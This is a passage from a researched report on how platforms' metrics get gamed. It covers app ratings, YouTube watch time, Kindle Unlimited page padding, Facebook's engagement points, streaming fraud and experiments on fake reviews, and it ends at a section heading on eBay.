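Developers can buy ratings in much the same way as installs. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) found 361 campaigns on a website for small paid tasks that asked workers to install, test or rate apps. The campaigns offered 16,934 tasks for a total of $8,375, or about $0.49 each. One campaign asked workers to open an app for 30 seconds and then rate it, with an "optional" suggestion of three, four or five stars.

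Developers can also raise their ratings lawfully by choosing when to ask for them. A developer who writes a custom request could first ask users whether they are happy and send only the happy ones to the store. Apple bans such requests, and its March 2020 guidelines put the ban in a new section on reviews, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines on Spam, Push Notifications* (2020). Developers must use Apple's standard prompt, which they can show up to three times in 365 days.

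The limit reduces nagging but does not make the ratings representative. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to ask when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after completing a level, which is a mild, lawful form of gaming. But according to RevenueCat, which makes subscription software for apps, Apple has started rejecting apps that request a rating while new users are still setting them up. Some of these apps had collected thousands of five-star ratings before users had done anything meaningful.

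Prompts can also delay the drop in a score when a product gets worse. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) studied Steam, a computer game store where a prompt had brought in additional reviews. A game's public rating label fell in only 9% of the months when a separate signal showed that players' opinion of the game had declined. It also fell in 3% of other months, and these falls were false alarms. The study estimates that without the additional reviews, the label would have fallen in 13% to 30% of the months with a decline and in 7% to 20% of other months. The ranges are wide because they depend on how the people who responded to the prompt would have reacted to a decline. At the lower end, the difference from the actual figures could be due to chance.

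### What Apple's removal figures leave out

Apple publishes yearly figures on manipulation in its store. The table combines figures from Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) and *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and reviews processed | Over 1.2 billion | Over 1.3 billion |
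| Fraudulent ratings and reviews removed or blocked | Over 143 million | Nearly 195 million |
| Deceptive apps kept out of search results | Nearly 9,500 | Nearly 7,800 |
| Apps kept off the charts | Over 7,400 | Nearly 11,500 |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of fraudulent ratings that Apple stopped rose by about 36%, while the number of apps it kept out of search fell by about 18%. Like other enforcement counts, these don't show whether fraud in the store became less common. Apple also describes its action on ratings differently in the two reports, saying that it "removed" them in 2024 but blocked them before they appeared in 2025.

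Apple's figures also don't show how many fake ratings get through. Apple would report stopping 195 million in 2025 whether people submitted 200 million and 5 million appeared, or submitted 390 million and 195 million appeared. Outsiders could estimate the share that gets through by buying a known number of ratings and counting how many appear, much as Farooqi and colleagues did with installs.

Independent checks from 2026 show that some deceptive apps pass review, but they don't show how many. In *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Saleh (2026) found 19 apps in 12 days that had passed Apple's review as harmless tools. Their developers then used a remote switch to turn them into imitations of Meta's Ads Manager, which businesses use to run adverts on Facebook. Apple says it removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for similar bait-and-switch tactics, up from over 17,000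 in 2024.

Two of the fake apps appeared above Meta's real one when users searched for "ads manager", because their developers had bought the advertising slot at the top of the results, so they did not need paid installs or ratings. When Saleh logged in to one of the fake apps with a test account in 2025, the account's advertising business disappeared within four hours. In a commentary on the investigation, *Fake Apps Bypass Apple App Review, Then Rank First as Apple Ads*, Heer (2026) notes that the apps seemed to share a template but each came from a different developer account, so the threat of a ban probably did little to deter them.

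## Company records and audits of content platforms that changed their metric

After Google began ranking apps partly by engagement, developers could buy engagement from the same networks that sold them installs. YouTube, Kindle Unlimited, Facebook and the music-streaming services have also changed what they count or reward, and most of the changes have public dates. The companies have explained their reasons at some length but have published much less about how creators responded, so the evidence on that comes mainly from leaked documents, court cases, journalists and creators' complaints.

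### YouTube's moves from clicks to minutes to surveys

Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team valued video views above everything else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, engineers used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged. The team then noticed that users often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* compared the old system to suggesting a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing.

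In March 2012 YouTube made time watched the leading signal for recommendations, and it reported that views immediately fell by 20%. It extended the change to search in October, summing up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching". The drop in views is consistent with YouTube's explanation that people click less when they find the right video on the first try, but it doesn't show that they were happier with what they watched.

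YouTube also had a commercial reason. YouTube (2012) told creators that people watched over four billion hours of its videos a month, but that the average household watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube "a lot of growing to do".

YouTube also told creators that it didn't matter whether their videos lasted one minute or one hour. But a system that only adds up minutes can strongly favor longer videos, even when most viewers don't finish them. A one-minute clip that everybody finishes adds one minute per viewer, while a 20-minute video that people abandon a quarter of the way through adds five. The announcement gave no formula, so creators could not tell from it whether YouTube corrected for length.

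The evidence here that creators padded their videos in response is thin. Will Video for Food, a video maker's blog, named two daily vloggers, CharlesTrippy and Shaytards, who had worked out two or three years earlier that long videos mattered. The blogger's explanation was that viewing time had already counted for something before 2012. Two successful channels don't show what creators in general did, and longer videos may have suited their audiences.

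YouTube then turned to surveys, because people also watched videos they later regretted. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that in 2016 the company had changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured with surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

YouTube counts viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars. Suppose two videos each get 100 hours of viewing, and viewers who gave those ratings account for 80 hours of the first and 30 of the second. At that rate, the second video would need about 267 hours of viewing to match the first, so padding a video helps only if viewers still rate it highly.

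Survey answers should also be harder to buy than views. A creator can hire bots to watch a video but can't control whether YouTube surveys them. The weak point is the model that predicts ratings for viewers who skip the survey. YouTube tests it on survey answers held back from training, but this only measures its accuracy for people who respond, who may differ from everyone else. And if the model treats likes as a sign of satisfaction, a creator who begs for likes could raise the predicted rating without making viewers any more satisfied.

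YouTube reports that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. This suggests that satisfaction and viewing time need not conflict, though the figure is the company's own and covers one type of video. Mozilla has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Fortune's 2019 report gives this view some support, since the two new metrics it described were "quality watch time" and total time on the site.

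### Payment per book and per page on Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's e-book subscription service. In 2018 readers paid $9.99 a month to read as many of the included books as they liked, according to Axios' *What we're reading* (2018). Each month Amazon sets the size of a fund and divides it among the self-published authors in the programme.

Until July 2015, Kindle Unlimited paid an author a flat sum each time a borrower reached 10% of a book (Packer, *Kindle Unlimited turns to pay-per-page for author royalties*). The last such payment, for June, was $1.35 (Packer, *228 KENPs is average read per borrow on Kindle Unlimited*). A reader reaches 10% of a 30-page pamphlet on page 3, so a pamphlet earned as much as a novel for far less writing, and many of the books in the programme were very short.

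Amazon then began paying for each page the first time a customer read it. In its announcement, reproduced in *Sunday round-up of the blog sites with info on #kindleunlimited* (Parkes, 2015), Amazon said that authors had asked it to "better align payout with the length of books and how much customers read."

The table compares the two rules for a reader who reaches the last page. It uses a rate of $0.0045 a page, which is about the average that ScribeCount's *Kindle Unlimited* gives for mid-2025.

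| What the author publishes | $1.35 per borrowed book | $0.0045 per page |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-page pamphlet | $1.35 | $0.14 |
| A 300-page novel | $1.35 | $1.35 |
| The same novel in ten 30-page parts | $13.50 | $1.35 |
| The same novel followed by 2,700 pages of filler | $1.35 | $13.50 |

Under the first rule, an author could earn ten times as much from the same novel by cutting it up, and under the second by padding it out. For ordinary books, paying per page still matches value to the buyer more closely, because an author whose readers give up on page 40 no longer earns as much as one whose readers finish. But the change also hurt honest writers of short books. The pamphlet's author loses 90% of the payment even if every reader finds it useful. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* warned that the new rule could sharply cut the earnings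 of whole classes of authors.

Schneier's *Amazon Unlimited Fraud* points out that Amazon recorded the furthest page a reader had reached and could not tell whether anyone had read the pages before it. Authors could therefore earn money from unread filler by getting readers to jump to the end. Some filled the back of a book with several other full-length novels and encouraged their fans to flip to the last page, according to Fire Star Press, a small publisher. Axios lists large fonts, wide spacing, ghostwritten material and links among the other methods, and puts the income from a 3,000-page book at about $14 per reader.

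Padding takes money mainly from other authors, because all the authors share one fund. *Amazon KU Payment Drops 11 Percent For August* (Cader, 2015) reports that Amazon divided $11.8 million among 2.3 billion pages in August 2015, or about half a cent each. If 10,000 readers of one padded novel had flipped to page 3,000, they would have accounted for 30 million of those pages, and the author would have earned about $154,000. Without the 2,700 pages of filler, the author would have earned about $16,000 and the rate per page would have been 1.2% higher. The padding would have cost the other authors about $138,000 in total, but each would have lost so little that few would notice.

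The rate per page fell by 11% from July to August, but this isn't evidence of padding, because more subscribers or more reading in the summer holidays would also have increased the number of pages.

Amazon has responded in several ways:

- **Standard page counts.** Amazon calculates a book's length using a standard font and spacing, so larger type should not make it count as longer. When Amazon revised the calculation, one 76,600-word novel shrank from 409 pages to 361, according to Packer, in *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount*.
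- **A cap.** An author can earn from at most 3,000 pages per title per customer. At $0.0045 a page, this still allows the $13.50 in the table.
- **A limit on bonus material.** Fire Star Press says that extra content could make up no more than 10% of a book's length, but that Amazon did not enforce the rule.
- **Legal action.** Amazon took claims to private arbitration against five people, whom it accused of manipulating reviews and inflating sales and royalties, Publishers Weekly reported.
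- **A ban on paying readers.** Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, its current rules, forbids authors to offer money, gifts, bonus content or entry to a contest in return for reading a book.

The first measure addresses formatting tricks but not real text that nobody wants to read. The rules and rates are well documented, but there is little evidence of how many authors cheated. Journalists and rival authors described the worst cases, and the rival authors had reason to be angry because the money paid to cheaters came out of their share.

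### Facebook's points for comments and shares

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing of videos and articles, which research had linked to lower well-being. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Facebook had another motive, according to internal documents described in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and the company feared that users might eventually leave.

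Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions". An internal system measured it in points:

- A like earned 1 point.
- An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5.
- A significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30.

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

Facebook's points system did not distinguish friendly conversations from quarrels. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If half of those comments counted as significant, they would have been worth 240,000 points before any multipliers, as much as 240,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed Facebook in autumn 2018 to say that his staff felt "pressure to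 make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

The change had some of the effects Facebook wanted. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

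The strongest evidence that creators adapted comes from an April 2019 internal report by two Facebook researchers. One Polish party's social media team told them it estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Stars and Stripes (2021), reporting on the same research trip to the European Union, adds that Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online.

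These are estimates that parties gave to Facebook, and nobody seems to have checked the 80% by counting posts. Politicians also have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, and Peretti had a reason to complain about the change, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% after it. But admitting to a more negative campaign is unflattering, the accounts came from several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists concluded that publishers and parties were turning to outrage. Some creators therefore probably did change what they posted, but this evidence doesn't show how many.

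Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence. That period began after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could have caused the rise regardless of the News Feed.

Facebook's staff proposed weakening the part of the formula known as "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this signal for civic and health information helped limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, by one manager's account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company had adopted interactions as a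 sign of whether people's time was well spent, but in this decision it treated them as the goal.

In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. He also argued that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and noted that partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that parties posted angrier material because of the ranking points.

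### Fake listeners and AI-made songs

Music-streaming services divide their revenue among artists each month based on plays. Where every play counts the same, short songs have an advantage, because an hour of two-minute songs produces 30 plays and an hour of four-minute songs produces 15. Kindle Unlimited once favored short books in the same way, with ten pamphlets earning ten times as much as one novel.

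Streaming fraud doesn't require human listeners. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, uploaded hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots stream them billions of times. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). The large catalogue presumably made the bots harder to spot. If 10,000 accounts each played 500 songs a day, a single song would get five million plays a day, but 250,000 songs would get only 20 each. Nobody could record that many songs by hand, so AI made this way of hiding the bots practical.

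Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) calls this the first US conviction for streaming fraud. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years. Smith also agreed to return the $8 million he made between 2017 and 2024, when he lied to streaming services that questioned his activity.

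The scheme took money from everyone paid from the same pools. Because the loss was spread among them, it may have had little real effect on any one artist or songwriter, as Smith's lawyers argued. But people don't report losses they don't notice, which may be partly why the scheme lasted seven years.

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI-made music. Such tracks made up roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). By April 2026 the share was 44%, or nearly 75,000 tracks a day, as Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* reports. The share peaked at over 50% in June.

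AI music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If 85% were fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. However, "up to 85%" may describe the worst period, and Deezer has some interest in showing that the problem is large because it licenses its detection software to other companies.

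Deezer does not pay royalties for streams that it identifies as manipulated. It also excludes every track it detects as fully AI-generated from its recommendations, more than 42 million of them by August 2026. AI generation is an imperfect proxy for fraud, because this second rule reduces the exposure of musicians whose AI songs people enjoy as much as that of someone like Smith, and it doesn't affect fraudsters who use bots to play a few human recordings. In July 2026 Deezer added a rule aimed more directly at abuse, under which it would take down AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

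Listeners would have trouble making these distinctions themselves. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that a year later, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggested that 57% of people had some. Some AI music therefore reaches real listeners, even if they play little of it. Deezer planned to let users exclude AI music from search results by the end of 2026.

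In summer 2026, Spotify announced "AI Persona" badges for AI-generated artists and said it would keep their music out of recommended playlists (Stereogum, *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges*, 2026). In October, it said it had taken more than 50 million AI and spam tracks out of recommendations over the past year and had removed more than 75 million spam tracks from the service (McNeal, *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, 2026). The 75 million figure may not be new, since the law firm Venable (2026) cited what appears to be the same number in September, for a 12-month period. Like Apple's counts of blocked ratings, neither figure shows how much spam remained.

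### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 without relying on the company's own account. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a simple chronological feed would have shown.

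Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, judging what each tweet's author felt, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Everyone rated both sets, so the study compares two selections made for the same person. It did not assign people to use one feed or the other.

The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the engagement-based feed scored higher than the chronological one.

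| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet in the engagement-based feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. Readers only slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. YouTube hoped its surveys would close this gap between what people do and what they say they want.

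To test ranking by survey answers, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-based one. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. A party could therefore do well under such a ranking while still insulting its opponents, provided that it reached only its own supporters.

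Choosing the less hostile of equally popular tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. But both versions chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them. A platform that could choose from thousands might find polite tweets from the other side that people were glad to read.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating 20 tweets one by one is not much like scrolling past them. But the results on the tweets' content did not depend only on the participants' judgement, because the language model GPT-4 labelled the same tweets broadly similarly.

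The audit measures which existing tweets the algorithm selects, not how authors adapt to it. If 10 of 100 available tweets are angry and the algorithm puts 5 of them in the top ten, the feed is half angry although no author has changed anything. If authors notice and write 20 angry tweets the following month, they have adapted. That increase would also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds could miss much of it. Milli and colleagues make a related point about an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which Guess and co-authors found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on users' polarisation over periods of up to three months. The experiment did not capture any effect of ranking on what people post.

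A study of American local parties gets closer to measuring adaptation, because it covers the period when Facebook's metric changed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled compared with those of Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, even though the Democrats posted more. The researchers think Facebook's ranking may have been responsible but say it is hard to be sure. Shares depend on the algorithm and the readers as well as on what a party writes, so researchers would have to examine the posts themselves to isolate adaptation, for instance by comparing how angry the same parties' posts were on Facebook and on Twitter before and after January 2018.

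## Experiments on what gamed signals cost shoppers

Fake reviews raise sales, but researchers cannot tell from sales figures whether buyers would have been happier with a different product. To find out, they need to know how good each product is and choose at random which shoppers see the fake reviews.

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, ran this kind of experiment with about 10,000 British adults in February 2020. Which?, a British consumer group that tests products, funded the research and supplied the quality ratings. Its own publication, *The real impact of fake reviews*, describes the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

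### A mock shop with one bad product

Participants shopped for headphones, a dash cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner on pages that looked like Amazon's. Each saw five real products at the same price. Which? had rated one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", and the other three fell in between. Participants did not see these ratings. They entered a draw to win whatever they picked, so they had some reason to choose well.

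The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the shop. All the fakery promoted the worst product.

| Version of the shop | Chose the worst product | Chose a middling one | Chose the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings and reviews | 10.5% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% | 57.1% | 26.7% |
| Inflated rating and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
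| Inflated rating and crude fake reviews | 21.5% | 54.5% | 24.0% |
| Inflated rating, fake reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 50.6% | 24.7% |
| The same, with a warning banner | 18.9% | 57.1% | 23.9% |

The inflated rating was about 4.8 stars, up from between 2.9 and 3.8. The shop sorted products by rating, so the higher rating also moved the product up the page. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the stars from the effect of position. The fake written reviews replaced the seven on the product's page and were very positive apart from one complaint.

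The crude fake reviews worked almost as well as the better ones, although two reviewers praised a face cream and another admitted that the seller had offered a gift. People who saw the crude fakes were slightly less likely to say they had read the reviews, and anyone who skipped the reviews would have seen only the 4.8-star rating.

According to Which?, people who used Amazon more than once or twice a month were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely than others to choose the worst product when it had fake reviews. They also finished the task about 30 seconds faster, which may partly explain their choices.

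### Putting a price on the wrong choice

To estimate what these mistakes cost, Akesson and colleagues surveyed another 1,000 people, who saw full information about the products, including Which?'s test scores. Each person named the most they would pay for each product. The researchers drew a product and a price at random for the lottery winners. Winners who had named more than that price paid it from their prize money and got the product, while the others kept all the money. People had a reason to be honest, because naming a false amount could hurt them but never help them.

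| | Price in the shop | Average value of the best | Average value of a middling one | Average value of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | £25 | £26 | £16 | £6 |
| Dash cam | £50 | £54 | £36 | £14 |
| Vacuum cleaner | £150 | £132 | £96 | £36 |

Someone who picks the worst vacuum cleaner instead of a middling one therefore loses about £60. The average loss among everyone who saw the inflated rating and the fake written reviews was £7.16, though most of them chose as they would have anyway. If the additional 12.6% who chose the worst product bore the whole loss, it would come to about £57 each.

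Akesson and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 12 cents per dollar spent. This matches £7.16 divided by £58.85, the average value of what people chose in the honest shop. The loss would be smaller as a share of list prices, because most of the products were worth less to people than they cost.

The values also depend on how much people trust Which?, because they saw its recommendations in the survey. A "Don't Buy" label probably lowers what anyone would pay. A buyer who found the vacuum cleaner adequate would lose less than £60.

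More importantly, every shopper in the fake-review groups saw a bad product with heavily faked reviews among only five options. On the real Amazon, many searches may not turn up such a product, and some products with fake reviews are mediocre rather than terrible. This helps explain why the loss in the experiment is much larger than Gandhi and colleagues' estimate for the whole market.

### A smaller effect from text alone

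*Fake Online Reviews Research* (Alma Economics, 2023) describes a second experiment, commissioned by the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Its 4,818 participants each chose among three similar products of one type, such as kettles or keyboards. All three had the same price and a 4.5-star rating. In some groups, 5 of the 25 reviews for one randomly chosen product were fake.

Among the roughly 3,250 people who looked at all three products, well-written fakes raised the likelihood of choosing the product by 3.1 percentage points, while crude ones lowered it by 5.3 points. Alma reports both effects as statistically significant, but with about 540 people in each group, the 3.1-point increase is not much larger than the variation expected by chance.

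The headline figures of 12.6 and 3.1 points overstate the difference between the two experiments. Alma did not change the star ratings, so its result is better compared with the 6.8 points that written reviews added in the first experiment. Fake reviews also replaced nearly everything a shopper could read about the product in the first experiment, but were only one in five reviews in Alma's shop. The effect also depended on the type of product. Alma found an effect of 7.8 points for electronics, which are closest to what the first experiment sold, and almost none for household goods.

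Crude fakes attracted buyers in Which?'s shop and repelled them in Alma's, possibly because the products' honest reviews differed. The honest reviews of Which?'s worst products were largely negative, while those of Alma's products matched their 4.5 stars. A crude fake such as "HOW do I GET MY £20 VOUCHEER?" may be less persuasive than honest praise but still harm the seller less than an honest complaint.

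Alma did not measure what buyers lost. It put the fakes on a randomly chosen product, so people who switched to it may have ended up with something just as good. To estimate the national cost, it assumed that a misled buyer loses 50% to 90% of the purchase price, and arrived at £50 million to £312 million a year. The values in the table above suggest that a buyer loses about 40% by switching from a middling product to the worst one, and roughly two-thirds to four-fifths by switching from the best to the worst. Alma's assumption therefore seems high for a typical mistake.

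Alma also repeated the calculation with Akesson and colleagues' results and got £115 million. It appears to have multiplied £7.6 billion of affected spending by both the 12.6-percentage-point increase in bad choices and the 12% loss. But the 12% is an average over all shoppers, including those who chose well, so it already reflects how many chose badly, and the extra multiplication makes the estimate too low. Multiplying by the 12% alone would give about £900 million, though that assumes people spent the whole £7.6 billion on pages as heavily faked as the mock shop's.

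### Warnings and notices

The banner in Akesson and colleagues' experiment warned that some reviews might be fake and gave tips for spotting them, such as reading the comments instead of relying on stars. It did not say which product to avoid. It cut the share of people choosing the worst product from about 25% to 19%, still well above the 10.5% in the honest shop.

Almost everyone who avoided the worst product because of the warning banner chose a middling one, and the share choosing the best one did not rise. The banner seems to have made people suspicious of the worst product without helping them recognise a good one.

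The researchers estimate that the banner recovered about 44% of the lost value, or £3 per person, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about £6. The banner was on every page, but participants did only one shopping task. People who saw it every time they shopped might stop noticing it.

Alma tested a vaguer notice, which stated that the platform had taken steps to moderate misleading content, and concluded that the notice made no difference. This conclusion is uncertain because Alma describes its estimates as comparisons with the group that saw only honest reviews and no notice. If so, shoppers who saw both the notice and the well-written fakes were no more likely than that group to choose the product, which would mean that the fakes stopped working. If the estimates instead measure the additional effect of the notice, Alma's conclusion holds.

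### What a mock shop leaves out

Neither experiment required participants to spend their own money. The prize draw gave Akesson and colleagues' participants a modest stake, and 60% said they spent as much time on the task as they normally would. Alma's participants had no stake in their choice. Alma argued that a prize might have led them to guess which product was best instead of choosing what they liked, but participants who would not receive the kettle they chose also had little reason to read its reviews carefully.

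Participants could not leave without choosing something, either. Some real shoppers who feel unsure would buy nothing, or go to another shop.

A returns policy would reduce the loss when a fault shows up quickly. Someone who sends back a weak vacuum cleaner in the first week loses some time and perhaps the postage. The policy would help much less with a battery that fails after a year.

The experiments also ended after one choice, so participants could not learn from a bad purchase or warn others about it. On Amazon, disappointed customers post one-star reviews that gradually lower an inflated rating. The experiments therefore measure the harm from fake reviews when they are most effective, before buyers' reviews bring the rating down.

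Sellers in the experiment could not respond. In a real market, competitors might help buyers by cutting prices, but they might also buy fake reviews themselves, which would not help buyers. The size and even the direction of the combined error are hard to judge.

### AI-written reviews and summaries

Alma produced its crude fakes with GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Newer models write much better ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) showed 288 British adults 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which the researchers had prompted to include slang and occasional typos. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as chance, and accepted 64% of the fakes as real.

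Seven AI models did no better on the same reviews, and together they caught only about 9% of the fakes. The models were from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

The study tested detection, not purchases. But if crude fakes put off attentive shoppers, as Alma found, AI lets sellers avoid one of the few penalties for badly written fakes. Verifying that reviewers bought the product becomes more important, though reviewers can still pass that check if sellers refund them.

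Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested AI summaries of reviews in a randomised experiment with 278 Americans. They reworded real Amazon summaries to make opposite versions, so that a camera's autofocus was "fast" in one and "slow" in the other. Participants said how they felt about each product and how likely they were to buy it, first from the description alone, then after seeing either the summary or the reviews, and again after seeing both.

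Summaries changed people's opinions more when they came before the reviews, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Participants still rated the reviews as more helpful, so they may not have noticed how much the summary influenced them. Amazon shows its summary above the reviews. If summaries give fake reviews too much weight, as Zhai and Ching argue, that placement would increase the fake reviews' influence. The experiment measured only stated intentions and had no measure of quality, so it cannot show how much a misleading summary harms shoppers.

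None of these shopping experiments tested fake negative reviews of a good product. This may matter more as AI makes such reviews easier to produce. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) found in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* that unverified reviews on Trustpilot became more negative than verified ones in the week after new OpenAI models came out, which could reflect attacks on rivals.

### When shoppers distrust honest reviews

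Shoppers who become suspicious of reviews can also lose by ignoring honest ones. Akesson and colleagues include a small model that shows how. Let θ be the share of genuine customers who would review a product favourably, and let q be the probability, in the shopper's mind, that a given review is genuine. Fake reviews in the model are always positive. Reading one positive review raises the shopper's estimate of θ by

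q Var(θ) / (1 − q(1 − E[θ])),

where E[θ] is the estimate beforehand and Var(θ) measures how unsure the shopper is.

Suppose a shopper knows nothing about a kettle and considers every value of θ equally likely, so their estimate of θ starts at 50%. A positive review raises it to 67% if the shopper is certain the review is genuine, but only to 56% if they think it has an even chance of being fake. The shopper discounts genuine reviews as much as fake ones because they can't tell which are which.

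The formula also implies that distrust hurts unknown sellers most. Shoppers already have a fairly firm opinion of an established brand, so Var(θ) is small and reviews matter little. A good newcomer has only its reviews to persuade people, so distrust makes its cold-start problem worse. The warning banner may have had some of this effect, since people who saw it were 4 percentage points more likely to say they had chosen by brand.

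In Meng and colleagues' test, people called 34% of the real reviews fake, and they were more likely to doubt favourable ones. They had been asked to look for fakes, so ordinary shoppers may be less suspicious. But based on the values in Akesson and colleagues' survey, a shopper who dismisses honest praise for the best vacuum cleaner and buys a middling one loses £11 to £49, depending on the model.

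Evidence that distrust of reviews often makes shoppers miss good products is weak. In an experiment by Akesson and colleagues, people who said they distrusted Amazon's reviews were less drawn to the worst product when it had fake written reviews, and there was no clear sign that they missed the best one more often. The researchers put the loss from fakes at 8 cents per dollar for these people and 13 cents for those who trusted reviews, but their detailed results show almost the same loss for both groups. The experiment did not assign people to trust or distrust reviews, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

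Gandhi and colleagues find that mistrust causes purchasing mistakes, but that stronger price competition largely makes up for them. A mock shop with fixed prices cannot measure that benefit. It could measure the mistakes by showing the warning banner to shoppers when every review is honest, but none of Akesson and colleagues' six groups saw that combination.

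## Tests of redesigned ratings and rankings in live marketplaces

Tests in live marketplaces, unlike those in mock shops, can show whether sellers respond to a new rule by improving, leaving or looking for another trick. Economists have been able to study several changes eBay made to its ratings and search results, and Airbnb and the Chinese marketplace Taobao have also tried changes. Some of these tests were randomised experiments, while others compared sellers before and after a change that applied to everyone at once.

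### Why most eBay users had perfect records

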